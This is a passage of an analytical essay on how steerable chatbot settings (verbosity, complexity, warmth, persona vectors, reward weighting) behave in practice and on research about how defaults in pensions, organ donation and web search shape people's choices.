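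*HelpSteer2* interprets the lower figures for verbosity and complexity as a sign that these qualities influenced the annotators less. That may be right, but much else changed at the same time. Stronger models wrote the responses, and the average length tripled from 497 characters to 1,493. Among short responses, a longer one may well contain something the user needed, but extra length adds less to responses that are already long. Most prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, whereas the earlier prompts were business tasks, many with long documents attached. The annotators scored the two responses to each prompt one after the other, several people scored each response, and the team filtered the results more heavily. Changes in how people understood the attributes are only one possible cause of the shift.

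Correctness and helpfulness scores have a correlation of 0.943, so correctness accounts for about 89% of the variation in helpfulness. This is unsurprising, since the guideline for correctness includes covering everything the prompt requires, which is much of what people mean by helpful. A user with separate settings for the two would therefore be adjusting nearly the same thing with both.

The scale also shifted. The average verbosity score rose only from 1.53 to 2.00 while length tripled, so similar scores now went to much longer text. Because the new responses were much longer and more complex, the team lowered its standard settings for complexity and verbosity from 4 to 2. Someone who kept asking for 4 would have been asking for longer, more complex text than before.

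### From scores to comparisons and prompts

Nvidia has since moved away from attribute scores and has deprecated *nemotron-4-340b-reward*, a hosted model that graded responses on the five attributes. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 40,000 comparisons between pairs of responses instead of separate scores. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part.

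The guidelines for that dataset still covered complexity, but the top score now went to text that takes deep expertise to understand, instead of text that an expert could have written. A physicist's clear explanation of relativity could lose points under the new wording. For the comparisons, the guidelines ranked helpfulness first, then correctness, coherence, verbosity and complexity. Verbosity and complexity normally only broke ties, and annotators who considered two responses tied had to lean towards the shorter one. A menu of weights would have let users decide that order. The team excluded comparisons on which annotators disagreed widely, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something.

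Another approach lets people name the quality they want. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to judge whether a response satisfies a principle, such as clarity, that whoever runs the model can supply. The team had a language model extract about 1.2 million principles from annotators' written comments. They then used software to measure how similar the phrases were, so that "correctness" and "accuracy" could count as agreement, and kept about 100,000 principles, most of them single words. Anyone can type "clarity", but no written definition comes with it, and its meaning still depends on the developer's data, specifically the comments that passed the filter.

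Lee and colleagues put a one-line description of each objective in the prompt, along with the user's percentages. They define helpfulness as providing a "thorough, professional, fact-rich response with details", and humour as keeping the response brief and casual, with quick clarifying questions or playful asides. The reward for humour came from a classifier that sorts text into humorous and not humorous, which they note favours brief, casual replies over long explanations. A user who asks for more humour may therefore get a shorter answer and a question back. Some of the conflict between humour and helpfulness in their experiments comes from these definitions, because a response can hardly be both brief and thorough. A developer can edit the descriptions in seconds, but editing them after training doesn't change what the classifier rewarded.

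Longer descriptions of attributes don't necessarily distinguish them from each other. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) tests whether reward models can follow different users' values and preferences. Its instructions for making a text more verbose include using "longer, more complex and sophisticated sentence structures" and adding qualifying statements. A preference for verbose text in that test is therefore also a preference for more complex and more hedged text, even though the test treats confidence as a separate attribute.

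### Labels and published definitions

A label might also change what users choose. For example, more people might raise a setting called "depth" than the same setting called "difficulty". Without a direct test, this is only a reasonable guess. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on splitting attributes, where people gave more weight to objectives described in more detail, but those experiments varied the detail and not just the name. The HelpSteer papers measured annotators and models, not users' responses to the names. A company with a live menu could easily test this by showing different users the same control under different names and comparing the settings they choose.

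Nvidia can fairly reply that a definition gives developers less power when outsiders can inspect and contest it. The company published its annotators' guidelines and released the data under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, so outsiders can tell that complexity had three meanings. It first released only combined scores for the second dataset, but its researchers later helped Zhang and colleagues publish the individual annotations and study the disagreement that the filter had hidden. OpenAI has published no comparable guideline for ChatGPT's Warm setting, so outsiders have nothing to check the setting's description against.

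Publication mainly helps people who have the time to read an appendix and the means to train another model. Someone using a service built on these models may see only the word "complexity" and a number, and can learn what the setting means only by changing it and comparing the answers.

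## How far a setting reaches and what else it changes

By trying out a setting, a user learns both what it means and how strongly it affects the output. Two settings with the same numerical range can differ greatly in their effects, and either can change qualities the user never mentioned. The developer's choices about scales and penalties explain some of these differences and side effects, but nobody chose the rest.

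### Equal weights on unequal scales

The effect of equal weights depends on the developer's scales, as it does with the unequal weights in the router example. Suppose a user gives candour and kindness a weight of 0.5 each. Answer A scores 0.9 for candour and 0.3 for kindness, and answer B scores 0.4 and 0.7, so A wins by 0.60 to 0.55. If the developer doubles the kindness scale, A scores 0.6 for kindness and B scores 1.4, so B wins by 0.90 to 0.75.

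The user can restore the first ranking by setting the weights to 2/3 for candour and 1/3 for kindness, which puts A ahead by 0.80 to 0.73. On the original scale, A wins whenever candour's weight is above 0.44, but after the doubling that weight must be above 0.62. Users whose candour weight falls between those figures get a different answer from before and have no way of knowing why.

Decision analysts face a similar problem when they ask people to rate importance from 0 to 10. According to *Prioritising data items for business analytics* (2020), this regularly distorts the results, partly because people read the numbers differently unless someone explains the scale. The paper instead uses swing weighting, in which people first pick the improvement that matters most to them, from a neutral level to a good one, and then rate the other improvements against it. A slider labelled "kindness" doesn't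 define the change being rated, but a chatbot could do so by asking whether going from an evasive answer to a candid one matters more than going from a blunt answer to a kind one.

### Putting scores on a common scale

Developers usually deal with unequal scales by normalising the scores before they apply the weights. A simple method is min–max scaling:

normalised score = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

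*Manifold Bandits* (2026), which concerns training language models on many tasks at once, gives this formula for scores with known limits, as a way to stop tasks with larger scales from getting too much emphasis. But the developer still has to decide what counts as the minimum and the maximum. With equal weights on candour and kindness, that decision is enough to change the winner:

| Limits used for scaling | A | B | Winner |
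|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 for both attributes | 0.60 | 0.55 | A |
| The lower and higher score of these two answers | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |
| 0 and 1 for candour; 0.2 and 0.8 for kindness, because the developer's sample texts fall in that range | 0.53 | 0.62 | B |

Another common method takes each response's score, subtracts the average for a group of responses, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. *Decomposer* (2026) points out that if developers add up the raw scores before normalising, the score that varies most can dominate the total, whatever the intended weights.

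In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) tested whether to normalise rewards before or after adding them. They trained a small model to call software tools, rewarding it separately for making the right call and using the right format. When they normalised the total, a response that met two yes-or-no requests could earn no more credit than a response that met one. Normalising each reward separately preserved the difference. The share of correctly formatted outputs rose from about 5% before training to 76% with the first method and 81% with the second. It was 0% when the team subtracted the average from the total without dividing by its standard deviation. The two rewards had the same weights throughout, so nobody could have predicted these results from the weights alone.

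Other designers disagree about whether to equalise scores. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes a system that weights each score by the inverse of its spread, then doubles the emphasis on the topic score to reflect its designers' priorities. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) instead keeps the ratios between scores, because standardising each one would erase their relative scale. Keeping the ratios makes sense only if someone deliberately made one score larger.

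Some scores have no common scale across prompts. If a reward model is trained only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, adding a constant to every score for that prompt doesn't affect how well the scores fit those comparisons. As *HelpSteer2* notes, a response that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another. Such scores can rank responses to the same prompt, but they make poor target levels.

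Even when rewards are on a common scale, changing a weight can have almost no effect if one goal is much easier than the other. Liu and colleagues also trained a model on maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying under a length limit. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight fell to 0.25.

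Changing the definition of the length reward had a larger effect than changing its weight. In training that normalised each reward separately, letting only correct answers earn the reward raised the share of overlong answers on AIME from 0.2% to 12.3% and accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%. After this change, adjusting the weight had steadier effects. The engineers fixed each weight before a training run, so they did not test a slider that users control, but a slider that sets weights in the same kind of sum could fail in the same way.

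### What the reference model allows

The penalty for moving away from the reference model sets a further limit. For two possible answers, A and B, the best model under that penalty gives them probabilities in this ratio:

P(A) / P(B) = [π_ref(A|x) / π_ref(B|x)] · exp([R_w(x, A) − R_w(x, B)] / β)

The user's weights affect only the gap between the two weighted totals. On the original scales, this gap runs from −0.4, with all the weight on kindness, to 0.5, with all the weight on candour. How much that changes the replies depends on β and on how often the reference model already gave the candid answer, A:

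| How often the reference model gives A | β | All weight on kindness | All weight on candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 1.8% | 99.3% |
| 50% | 1 | 40.1% | 62.2% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.02% | 60.0% |
| 1% | 1 | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.002% | 12.9% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.07% | 0.16% |

The same slider almost completely controls the answer in the top row but has no effect a user would notice in the bottom row. Doubling the scale of every attribute would leave all the rankings unchanged, but it would double the gap, which has the same effect as halving β.

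Target levels have a similar limit. *HelpSteer2* derives the ideal model for a requested set of scores, a:

P(y|a, x) ∝ P(a|x, y) · P(y|x)

P(y|x) is the probability that an ordinary fine-tuned model would write the response, and P(a|x, y) is the probability that the response deserves the requested scores. Suppose a user asks for candour, and a candid answer has an 80% chance of deserving the requested score while an evasive one has a 10% chance. If the ordinary model is candid 1% of the time, the ideal steerable model will be candid only about 7.5% of the time.

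A system can also change the user's weights while it is writing. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, steer an existing model without further training, by combining the probabilities it gives under several prompts that each describe one preference. The user supplies starting weights, and the system then recalculates them as the response grows:

w_k ∝ w_k(start) · exp(−R_k / τ)

R_k estimates how well the text so far serves preference k, and weight moves towards the preferences it serves less well. The developer sets τ, which controls how far the weights can move. Suppose a user gives expertise 0.8 and accessibility 0.2, and the text scores 1 point higher on expertise than on accessibility. When τ is 1, the weights become about 0.60 and 0.40. When τ is 0.5, they become about 0.35 and 0.65, so accessibility outweighs expertise even though the user ranked it lower.

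This design makes sense because models often neglect some preferences when a prompt lists several. In a small model, rebalancing raised the average score for the worst-served preference from 1.80 to 1.87 out of 5. Luo and colleagues also tried writing the weights into the prompts of models that weren't specially trained to follow them. The results were spread unevenly over the possible trade-offs between humour and helpfulness, while methods that trained on the two goals gave a smoother range.

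### How far two settings moved one model

When Wang and colleagues raised verbosity on their HelpSteer model, the average response length rose from 422 to 1,125 characters, but raising complexity increased the reading grade only from 8.489 to 9.104.

These changes can be roughly compared with the differences among the six models tested, whose average lengths ran from 604 to 1,351 characters and reading grades from 7.3 to 8.7. The verbosity setting changed length by nearly as much as the gap between the shortest and longest averages, but the complexity setting changed reading grade by less than half the gap between the lowest and highest grades. Someone who wanted simpler wording might have gained more by switching models than by lowering complexity.

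The reading grade doesn't measure changes in content, so it probably understates the complexity setting's effect. But a user would have seen the same five levels for both settings and couldn't have told from the numbers that one affected its measure far more than the other.

### Side effects

A tester has to measure several attributes at once to find out what else changes when a user asks for one thing. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite texts and measured reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length. They used fixed formulas so that errors in a learned scoring model could not distort the results. They scaled each attribute from 0 to 1, using the middle 95% of the values in a collection of news articles, social media posts, novels and plot synopses.

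The main test had 64 source texts with 32 goals each. Each goal changed three of the four attributes and left the fourth unchanged. The prompts were plain requests such as "make this slightly more formal", with "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones.

The researchers treat the source text, the user's goal and the model's rewrite as points in a space with one dimension for each attribute. Steering error is the straight-line distance between the goal and the rewrite. They also separate two kinds of failure. Miscalibration is how far the rewrite overshoots or undershoots in the requested direction, as a share of the change requested. Orthogonality measures side effects. It is the part of the movement from source to rewrite that is at right angles to the requested direction, as a share of the total movement.

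Suppose a text scores 0.3 for both difficulty and formality, and the user wants difficulty at 0.7 with no change in formality. The model returns a text that scores 0.6 for both. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32. Miscalibration is 0.25, because the model fell short by 0.1 on a requested change of 0.4. Orthogonality is about 0.71, because formality, which the user wanted unchanged, rose as much as difficulty.

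The median steering error was 0.452 for the largest Llama model, compared with 0.770 for picking levels at random. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters to 0.455 for the one with 70 billion. Side effects hardly improved. The best median for orthogonality was 0.718, about the same as in the example, so even that model typically moved about as far in unrequested directions as in the requested one.

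When users asked the Llama 3.3 model for harder text without mentioning formality, it usually made the text more formal too. Its median error was 0.404 when a request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions. Someone who wants difficult but casual prose therefore gets a less accurate result than someone who wants difficult, formal prose, even though no rule forbids the casual kind. Chang and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, so these error sizes may not hold for current ones.

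More detailed prompts did not solve the problem. Sampling many rewrites and keeping the one closest to the goal helped, which shows that the models could produce better rewrites but rarely did. However, this took a lot of computation, because doubling the number of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

Training worked better, at least in a simpler test with two attributes. Chang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model to minimise steering error, and the average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119. Side effects did not fall. Average orthogonality, which measures them, went from 0.147 to 0.160. The untrained model's score was lower partly because it copied the source text unchanged for 13% of the prompts, and a copy has no side effects.

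The choice of reward made a large difference. When the researchers rewarded the model only for hitting the requested change, average orthogonality worsened to 0.366. A developer who tests only whether a warmth setting produces warmth could cause such side effects without noticing. The researchers also report that training nearly closed the gap in side effects between requests that moved the two attributes together and requests that moved them apart, mostly by making the usual combinations worse. Orthogonality for those rose from 0.216 to 0.322. People with unusual tastes gained little, since orthogonality for the unusual combinations fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

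A setting can have side effects more serious than an unwanted change of tone. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports that training two 8-billion-parameter models to give shorter responses consistently made them less accurate. A user who asks for shorter responses may not expect them to be less accurate.

### Settings that act inside the model

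Developers can also build a slider that acts on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They average the activations over responses that show a trait, such as sarcasm, and subtract the average over responses that don't. The result is a persona vector, which they can add to the activations at different strengths while the model writes.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried this with 53 traits in two models. An automated judge scored how strongly each trait showed, from 0 to 100. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it. A steerable trait started below 70 and gained at least 10. A trait was intractable if it started below 70 and gained little, or if the method couldn't produce a usable vector for it.

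| Model | Steerable | Natural | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 24 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 29 | 5, plus "evil", for which the model refused to write examples |

All nine traits connected with carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. The vectors had their largest effects on traits that few people would want more of. The effect was largest for hyperbole in both models, and the top five also included impoliteness and hallucination in Qwen3-8B and sycophancy in gpt-oss-20b. A slider built this way would therefore have the most effect on the traits for which a developer has the most reason to restrict it.

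A "natural" trait may still be adjustable. A trait that already scores 70 or more has limited room to rise, and the audit only added vectors, so it didn't test how easily a user could turn such a trait down. The categories are also rough, because gpt-oss-20b judged its own responses as well as Qwen's.

Settings can also interfere with each other. Zeng and colleagues applied two vectors at once for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. Both traits appeared in 64 pairs, one overpowered the other in 67, and both weakened substantially in 40. Both traits were steerable in all 40 of those pairs, so a developer who tested each setting separately would have missed the interference.

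Prompting has generally worked better than adding vectors. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at three levels of detail, such as showing enthusiasm, using celebratory emphasis and including the word "hooray". In one model, prompts scored about 3 out of 4 at every level on a measure that combined the requested quality with fluency and relevance. The best vector method's score fell from 2.94 at the most general level to 1.72 at the most specific, and the scores of two simpler methods fell almost to zero.

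*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 steering methods on two models and measured their side effects on fluency, knowledge, reasoning, safety and other qualities. Stronger steering generally brought larger side effects, and any method acting on activations that had a stronger effect than prompting also did more damage overall. When the prompts were in languages other than English, steering often still had its intended effect, but the responses tended to become less relevant and less fluent.

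To compare the methods overall, Yang and colleagues put eleven kinds of damage on a common scale and chose to weight them equally. The rankings varied from one measure to another, so a user who cares mainly about one kind of damage might rank the methods differently.

### Deliberate limits and technical failures

If a setting does nothing, the user lacks control whatever the cause, but the cause matters for judging the developer's power. A company that caps a setting, or trains a model to refuse a request, exercises power by deciding what users may do, even when the decision is a good one. When a model makes difficult text more formal without being asked, the company may never have considered the question, and the user loses some control without the developer gaining it.

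The audit may classify a trait as intractable because safety training stops the model from writing examples of it, or because the trait produces no measurable signal in the test. Only the first is a deliberate limit, and readers can't tell from the label alone which one applies. Someone who sets Warm to Less in ChatGPT and sees little change has even less information about the cause.

Repeated sampling can narrow down the cause. If a model sometimes writes the response a user wants but rarely does so at the relevant setting, as in the rewriting tests, the model has the ability but the control isn't working reliably. Sampling can't show the developer's intent, because a large β chosen to restrict users would look the same from outside as one chosen to keep the text fluent. To determine intent, outsiders would need the developer's records of what it tested and why it chose the range.

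A technical failure can also become a choice once the developer knows about it. A developer that learns its complexity setting hardly works, or that its brevity setting makes answers less accurate, can fix the setting, warn users or leave it alone. Fixing it may be impractical, as sampling 128 answers to every request would be, but warning users takes little effort.

The relocation argument's claim about reach and side effects is well supported as a claim about causes, but weaker as a claim about who decides, because many of the limits and side effects in these tests weren't chosen by anyone. In those cases, user control has partly failed, but the decision hasn't moved to the menu's designer.

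## Why people keep defaults, and when they do not

How far a setting reaches matters only to people who change it. Everyone else gets the default, and according to the relocation argument, that is most people. Research on pensions, organ donation and search engines gives some idea of how much power whoever sets the default has as a result. But keep rates, the share of people who keep a default, are easy to confuse with default effects, which are how much changing the default changes what people end up with.

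### Why a high keep rate can mislead

Suppose 95% of users keep a chatbot's default warmth setting. If the company lowers the default and 95% keep the new one too, the company is deciding how warm most people's replies are. If most users turn the warmth back up, the original default just matched what they liked. An outsider who knows only the original 95% figure can't tell which is true.

If a share s of people keeps the default d, and the rest choose settings that average m, the average setting in the whole population is

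average = s · d + (1 − s) · m

Suppose a length setting runs from 1 to 5 and the default is 3. If 90% of users keep the default and the rest choose 2 on average, the overall average is 2.9. If the developer raises the default to 4 and nothing else changes, the average rises to 3.8. As long as 90% of users keep the default, moving it one step moves the average by 0.9, which looks like nearly complete control.

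But s and m can change when the default does. If only half of users keep the new default and the other half average 2.5, the overall average is 3.25, a rise of 0.35. If everyone who had kept the old default of 3 switches back to it, the average stays at 2.9 and the new default has no effect. To measure the effect, researchers need to compare similar people who faced different defaults.

### Saving for retirement

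*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) uses records from a large American health care and insurance company that changed the default for its 401(k) pension plan. Until April 1998, employees had to sign up to join. From then on, the company enrolled new employees automatically, put 3% of their pay into the plan and invested all of it in a money market fund, a low-risk fund that holds short-term debt. Employees could leave the plan, or change the percentage or the fund, at any time.

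After 3 to 15 months at the company, 86% of people hired under automatic enrolment were in the plan, compared with 37% of people hired the year before, who had to sign up. The company had also dropped a one-year waiting period, but Madrian and Shea checked this separately and found it made almost no difference.

Among the new employees, 61% kept the exact default, with 3% of pay going entirely into the money market fund. Only 1% of earlier employees had picked that combination for themselves, so nearly all of the 61% were there because of the default, rather than because the company had set it to what they would have chosen anyway.

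The new default led some people to save more and others to save less. The average contribution among people in the plan fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%, partly because many who would otherwise have saved nothing were now saving 3%. However, Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12% of the new employees would have joined anyway at a different rate, but ended up at 3% because of the default. If people outside the plan are counted as saving nothing, the average still rose from about 2.7% of pay to about 3.8%.

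The keep rate also varied widely with income. Of employees earning under $20,000 a year, 74% were at the exact default, compared with 30% of those earning between $70,000 and $79,000. The default affected even people who had changed something. About 30% of them kept all their money in the money market fund, compared with about 6% of employees hired in the two years before the change. In the formula, m had moved towards d, so treating m as fixed would understate the company's influence.

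### Organ donation

In an online experiment published in 2003, the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people to imagine that they had just moved to a new American state. Some read that residents were organ donors unless they said otherwise, and some read that residents were not donors unless they signed up. The rest had no default and had to choose. Changing the default took one mouse click. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, give the results, from which the last two columns here follow:

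| Default | Chose to be donors | Keep rate | Difference from no default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | 82% | 82% | 3 points more donors |
| None | 79% | – | – |
| Not a donor | 42% | 58% | 37 points fewer donors |

The default that more people kept had much less influence on what they chose. Most people kept the donor default, but nearly as many chose to be donors when they had no default, and the difference was not statistically significant. Fewer people kept the non-donor default, yet it lowered the share of donors by 37 percentage points compared with having no default.

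These were stated choices about an imaginary move, and nobody registered as a donor. The gap is even wider in real registers. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes sign-up rates in the high nineties in countries where people are donors unless they opt out, and far lower rates where people have to opt in. But countries also differ in other ways, and being on a register doesn't guarantee a transplant. The review *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019) concludes that the default is one of several factors that affect how many organs people donate, and recommends investing in the health services that support donation.

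### The average effect and its possible causes

Jachimowicz and colleagues also pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people, each comparing an opt-out default with an opt-in one. To combine outcomes as different as dollars saved and boxes ticked, they converted each result into Cohen's d:

d = (average under opt-out − average under opt-in) / standard deviation

The standard deviation here is the one within the two groups. For yes-or-no choices, where p is the share of people who choose the option, researchers can use

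d = 2 · arcsin(√p_opt-out) − 2 · arcsin(√p_opt-in)

This gives about 0.86 for the organ donation experiment, compared with an average of 0.68 across all 58 studies. At that average, if outcomes follow a bell curve, the typical person under the opt-out default scores higher than about 75% of people under the opt-in default. In the studies with yes-or-no outcomes, the average gap between the two defaults was 27 percentage points.

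An average effect of 0.68 is large for this kind of research, but it measures the difference between two opposite defaults. It doesn't show how much either default changed what people would have chosen without one. In the organ donation experiment, almost all of the difference came from the opt-in default.

The results also varied widely. Of the 58, 46 showed a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and two showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Chance accounts for only about 2% of the variation, so the average is a poor guide to any new case, such as a chatbot's settings menu.

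Jachimowicz and colleagues consider three reasons people keep defaults. The first is that keeping a default takes less effort than changing it. The second is that people take the default as an implied recommendation from whoever set it. The third is that the default becomes a reference point, so people see any alternative as gains and losses compared with the default, and tend to give the losses more weight.

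To test these explanations, two trained raters read how each study had set up its default and scored how strongly each cause would influence participants. Studies that scored higher on endorsement had larger effects, as did studies in which the default looked like the status quo. Effort scores had no detectable relationship with the size of the effect. This is weak evidence against effort as an explanation, because few of the experiments varied it much, whereas governments and companies sometimes do. Chile, for instance, at first let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement. The raters also had only descriptions of the studies, with no record of what participants were thinking.

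Madrian and Shea's records contain more direct evidence for endorsement. Some employees hired before the change had put off joining the plan until after it. The company never enrolled them automatically, so they had to choose a fund themselves. They were still much more likely than colleagues who had joined earlier to choose the money market fund, which was the default for new staff. According to Madrian and Shea, the most plausible explanation is that some employees took that default as the company's advice.

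Effort and delay also mattered. Among automatically enrolled participants, the share at the exact default fell from 92% to 57% over 15 months, which suggests that many wanted something else but took a while to arrange it. The 57% who remained could include people who were happy with the default and others who were still putting off the decision.

If users of a steerable model keep a default mainly because changing it takes effort, the developer can reduce the default's influence by making the menu easier to reach. If they keep it because they read it as expert advice, an easier menu will change little, and the developer would have to tell them that the setting is a matter of taste.

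### Whether published studies exaggerate

Journals publish striking results more readily than null ones, so an average of published studies can be too high. In 2022 this problem led to a public dispute over nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing any options. Defaults are one kind of nudge. Mertens and colleagues had averaged 447 effects of changes in choice architecture (how options are selected, described, ordered and preset) and found an effect size of d = 0.43.

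Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data and found no evidence of an average effect after correcting for the missing studies. They added that results varied within every category except finance, so some nudges might work even if the average one does not, according to PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging* (2022). The Conversation's *Nudge theory doesn't work after all, says new evidence review* reports that some researchers wanted the original paper retracted because it appeared to include studies based on faked data.

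Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objected to both sides' calculations because an average over such different interventions means very little. Maier's team replied in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, agreeing that the variation was an important issue. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reached a conclusion similar to that of Maier's team about attempts to change people's behaviour without paying them, again after adjusting for publication bias.

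The corrected averages cover many kinds of intervention, so they don't provide a better estimate for defaults than 0.68. Jachimowicz and colleagues ran their own checks for publication bias, and using one method they estimated that eight studies with larger effects were missing. Adding those studies would raise the average to 0.80. But they advise caution, because such checks are less reliable when results vary as much as these do. The true average could well be lower than 0.68, and nobody can say with confidence by how much.

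Individual studies with good comparison groups are better evidence than the average. In Madrian and Shea's study, the share of people at one exact combination rose from 1% to 61%, which is hard to dismiss as noise. Still, researchers may tend to publish data from companies where the change was dramatic. Madrian and Shea cite reports from two other firms with automatic enrolment. At one, 80% of employees were still at the default contribution rate after two years, and at the other, 65% were after about one year. Neither report has a comparison group, so these figures show that the defaults lasted but not what people would have done otherwise.

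### Asking people to choose

Researchers can also learn what a default does by removing it. An active choice requires people to pick an option before they continue. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) describes a financial services company that had unintentionally used this design. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the pension plan. The form came in a packet with others that the law required, and only about 5% of employees failed to return it. The company then replaced the paper forms with a telephone line. After that, employees who did nothing stayed out of the plan.

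Three months after starting, 69% of employees who were required to choose had enrolled, compared with 41% of those who had to phone to enrol. The gap narrowed to 17 percentage points after two years and to 5 points after three and a half. So the default mostly delayed people's decisions. Employees who had to phone took about thirty months to reach the enrolment rate that the others had reached in three.

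The two groups also differed in other ways. Employees with the form believed that if they didn't join at once they would have to wait until the following January. That may have hurried some of them, but it can't explain a gap that was still there two years later. The company also made the plan more attractive when it introduced the telephone line, so Carroll and colleagues think the true effect of requiring a choice was, if anything, larger than the measured gap. They found no sign that the deadline led people to choose their savings rates carelessly.

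Carroll and colleagues then built a mathematical model of when each design serves people best. In every period, a person at the default can spend time and effort to move to the savings rate that suits them. The effort required varies from day to day, so waiting for a convenient moment can be sensible, but people who give too much weight to the present wait too long. Active choice is best when people want very different things and tend to procrastinate. A default is better when most people want roughly the same thing, or when whoever sets it knows better than they do what would suit them.

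By this reasoning, response length and tone are reasonable candidates for active choice, since people's tastes in them differ. But a new user may have little idea what a warmer or more complex answer would look like, while an employee can at least work out what 6% of a salary is.

### Separating inattention from preference

Someone who keeps a default may prefer it, may find it too much trouble to change, or may never think about it. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that helps separate these explanations. The researchers recruited Americans who searched the web on desktop or laptop computers, recorded their searches through a browser extension, and analysed the 1,461 who stayed to the end. About 96% used Google. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes the experiment's results less vulnerable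 to selective reporting than most.

Researchers asked one randomly chosen group which search engine they wanted as their default and showed them how to set it. Only 1.2% of Google users picked Microsoft's Bing, while 14% of the much smaller group of Bing users switched to Google. So far, the evidence seems to suggest that people keep defaults because they prefer them, since those who had to choose mostly chose what they already had.

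Two other groups of Google users received money to try Bing. By the end of the experiment, two months after it began, the groups looked very different:

| What the Google users did | Bing's share of their searches |
|---|---|
| Chose a search engine without trying Bing | 2.5% |
| Accepted or declined payment to use Bing for two weeks, then chose | 22% |
| Accepted or declined $10 to make Bing their default for two days, then heard nothing more | About 40% |

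The gap between 2.5% and 22% arose because many people who had used Bing for two weeks liked it more than they had expected, and kept it when the researchers asked them to choose again. Being the default had protected Google partly by keeping them from trying Bing.

The gap between 22% and 40% is largely due to people who didn't get round to switching back, although more people had accepted the two-day offer than the two-week one. Of those who took the $10 for two days, 46% were still using Bing after two months. In a sample of people who had stayed with Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep using it.

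Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results and estimated that the cost of switching was negligible but that 34% of users never paid attention to the choice at all. A simplified version of their model shows how the keep rate and the default effect come apart. Let φ be the share of users who never pay attention, and q the share of all the others who prefer the default. If switching costs nothing and experience doesn't change anyone's mind, then

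keep rate = φ + (1 − φ) · q

If the company makes a different option the default, the inattentive users all move with it and nobody else does. The old option's share falls to (1 − φ) · q, so the default effect is simply φ:

| Attentive users who prefer the default | Keep rate | Share using the same option when it is not the default | Default effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97% | 63% | 34 points |
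| 50% | 67% | 33% | 34 points |
| 10% | 41% | 7% | 34 points |

Two developers with keep rates of 97% and 41% would have the same power over what people get. In the full model, which accounts for learning and for browsers that already start with Bing, making Bing the default everywhere would raise its share by 39 percentage points. It would also make users worse off by an estimated $73 each per year, because many would be using Bing despite strongly preferring Google.

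Allcott and colleagues also simulated a combination of the two designs, in which browsers start with Bing and ask people to choose later. Google's share fell by 15 points and users were about as well off as before. A chatbot could similarly give people one style for a few weeks and another for a few more, then ask which they want.

The participants were younger and better educated than the average American adult, and had signed up to take surveys for money. They may have been more willing than most people to change a setting for $10. The 34% estimate applies to search engines, and the share of chatbot users who never think about their settings could be higher or lower.

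### When defaults are weak

Defaults have less effect on people who already know what they want. In an extreme case cited by White and colleagues, Reiter and colleagues found that 75% of parents accepted the HPV vaccine for their sons when they had to opt in and only 52% when they had to opt out. People have firmer preferences about some chatbot attributes than others. Someone who hates emojis notices them in the first reply and has good reason to look for the setting. Few people have seen the same answer at two levels of warmth or complexity, so most are unlikely to have a firm view about either attribute.

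Trust also affects whether people keep defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set them. White and colleagues list a study of products such as computers and holiday packages in which sceptical consumers turned against the default settings. Users might likewise turn against a warm default if they suspected that the company had chosen it to keep them talking. Users who see the company as the expert on its own product would be more likely to keep its settings.

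Defaults may also have more effect when people decide quickly. White and colleagues gave participants a small bonus and asked whether they would donate it. The default was either to donate the money or to keep it, and in some versions people had only two seconds to decide. Defaults had a clear effect on quick decisions and little or none on slower ones. Two earlier experiments by other researchers found that time made no difference, but White and colleagues argue that even the fastest decisions in those experiments were too slow to reveal one.

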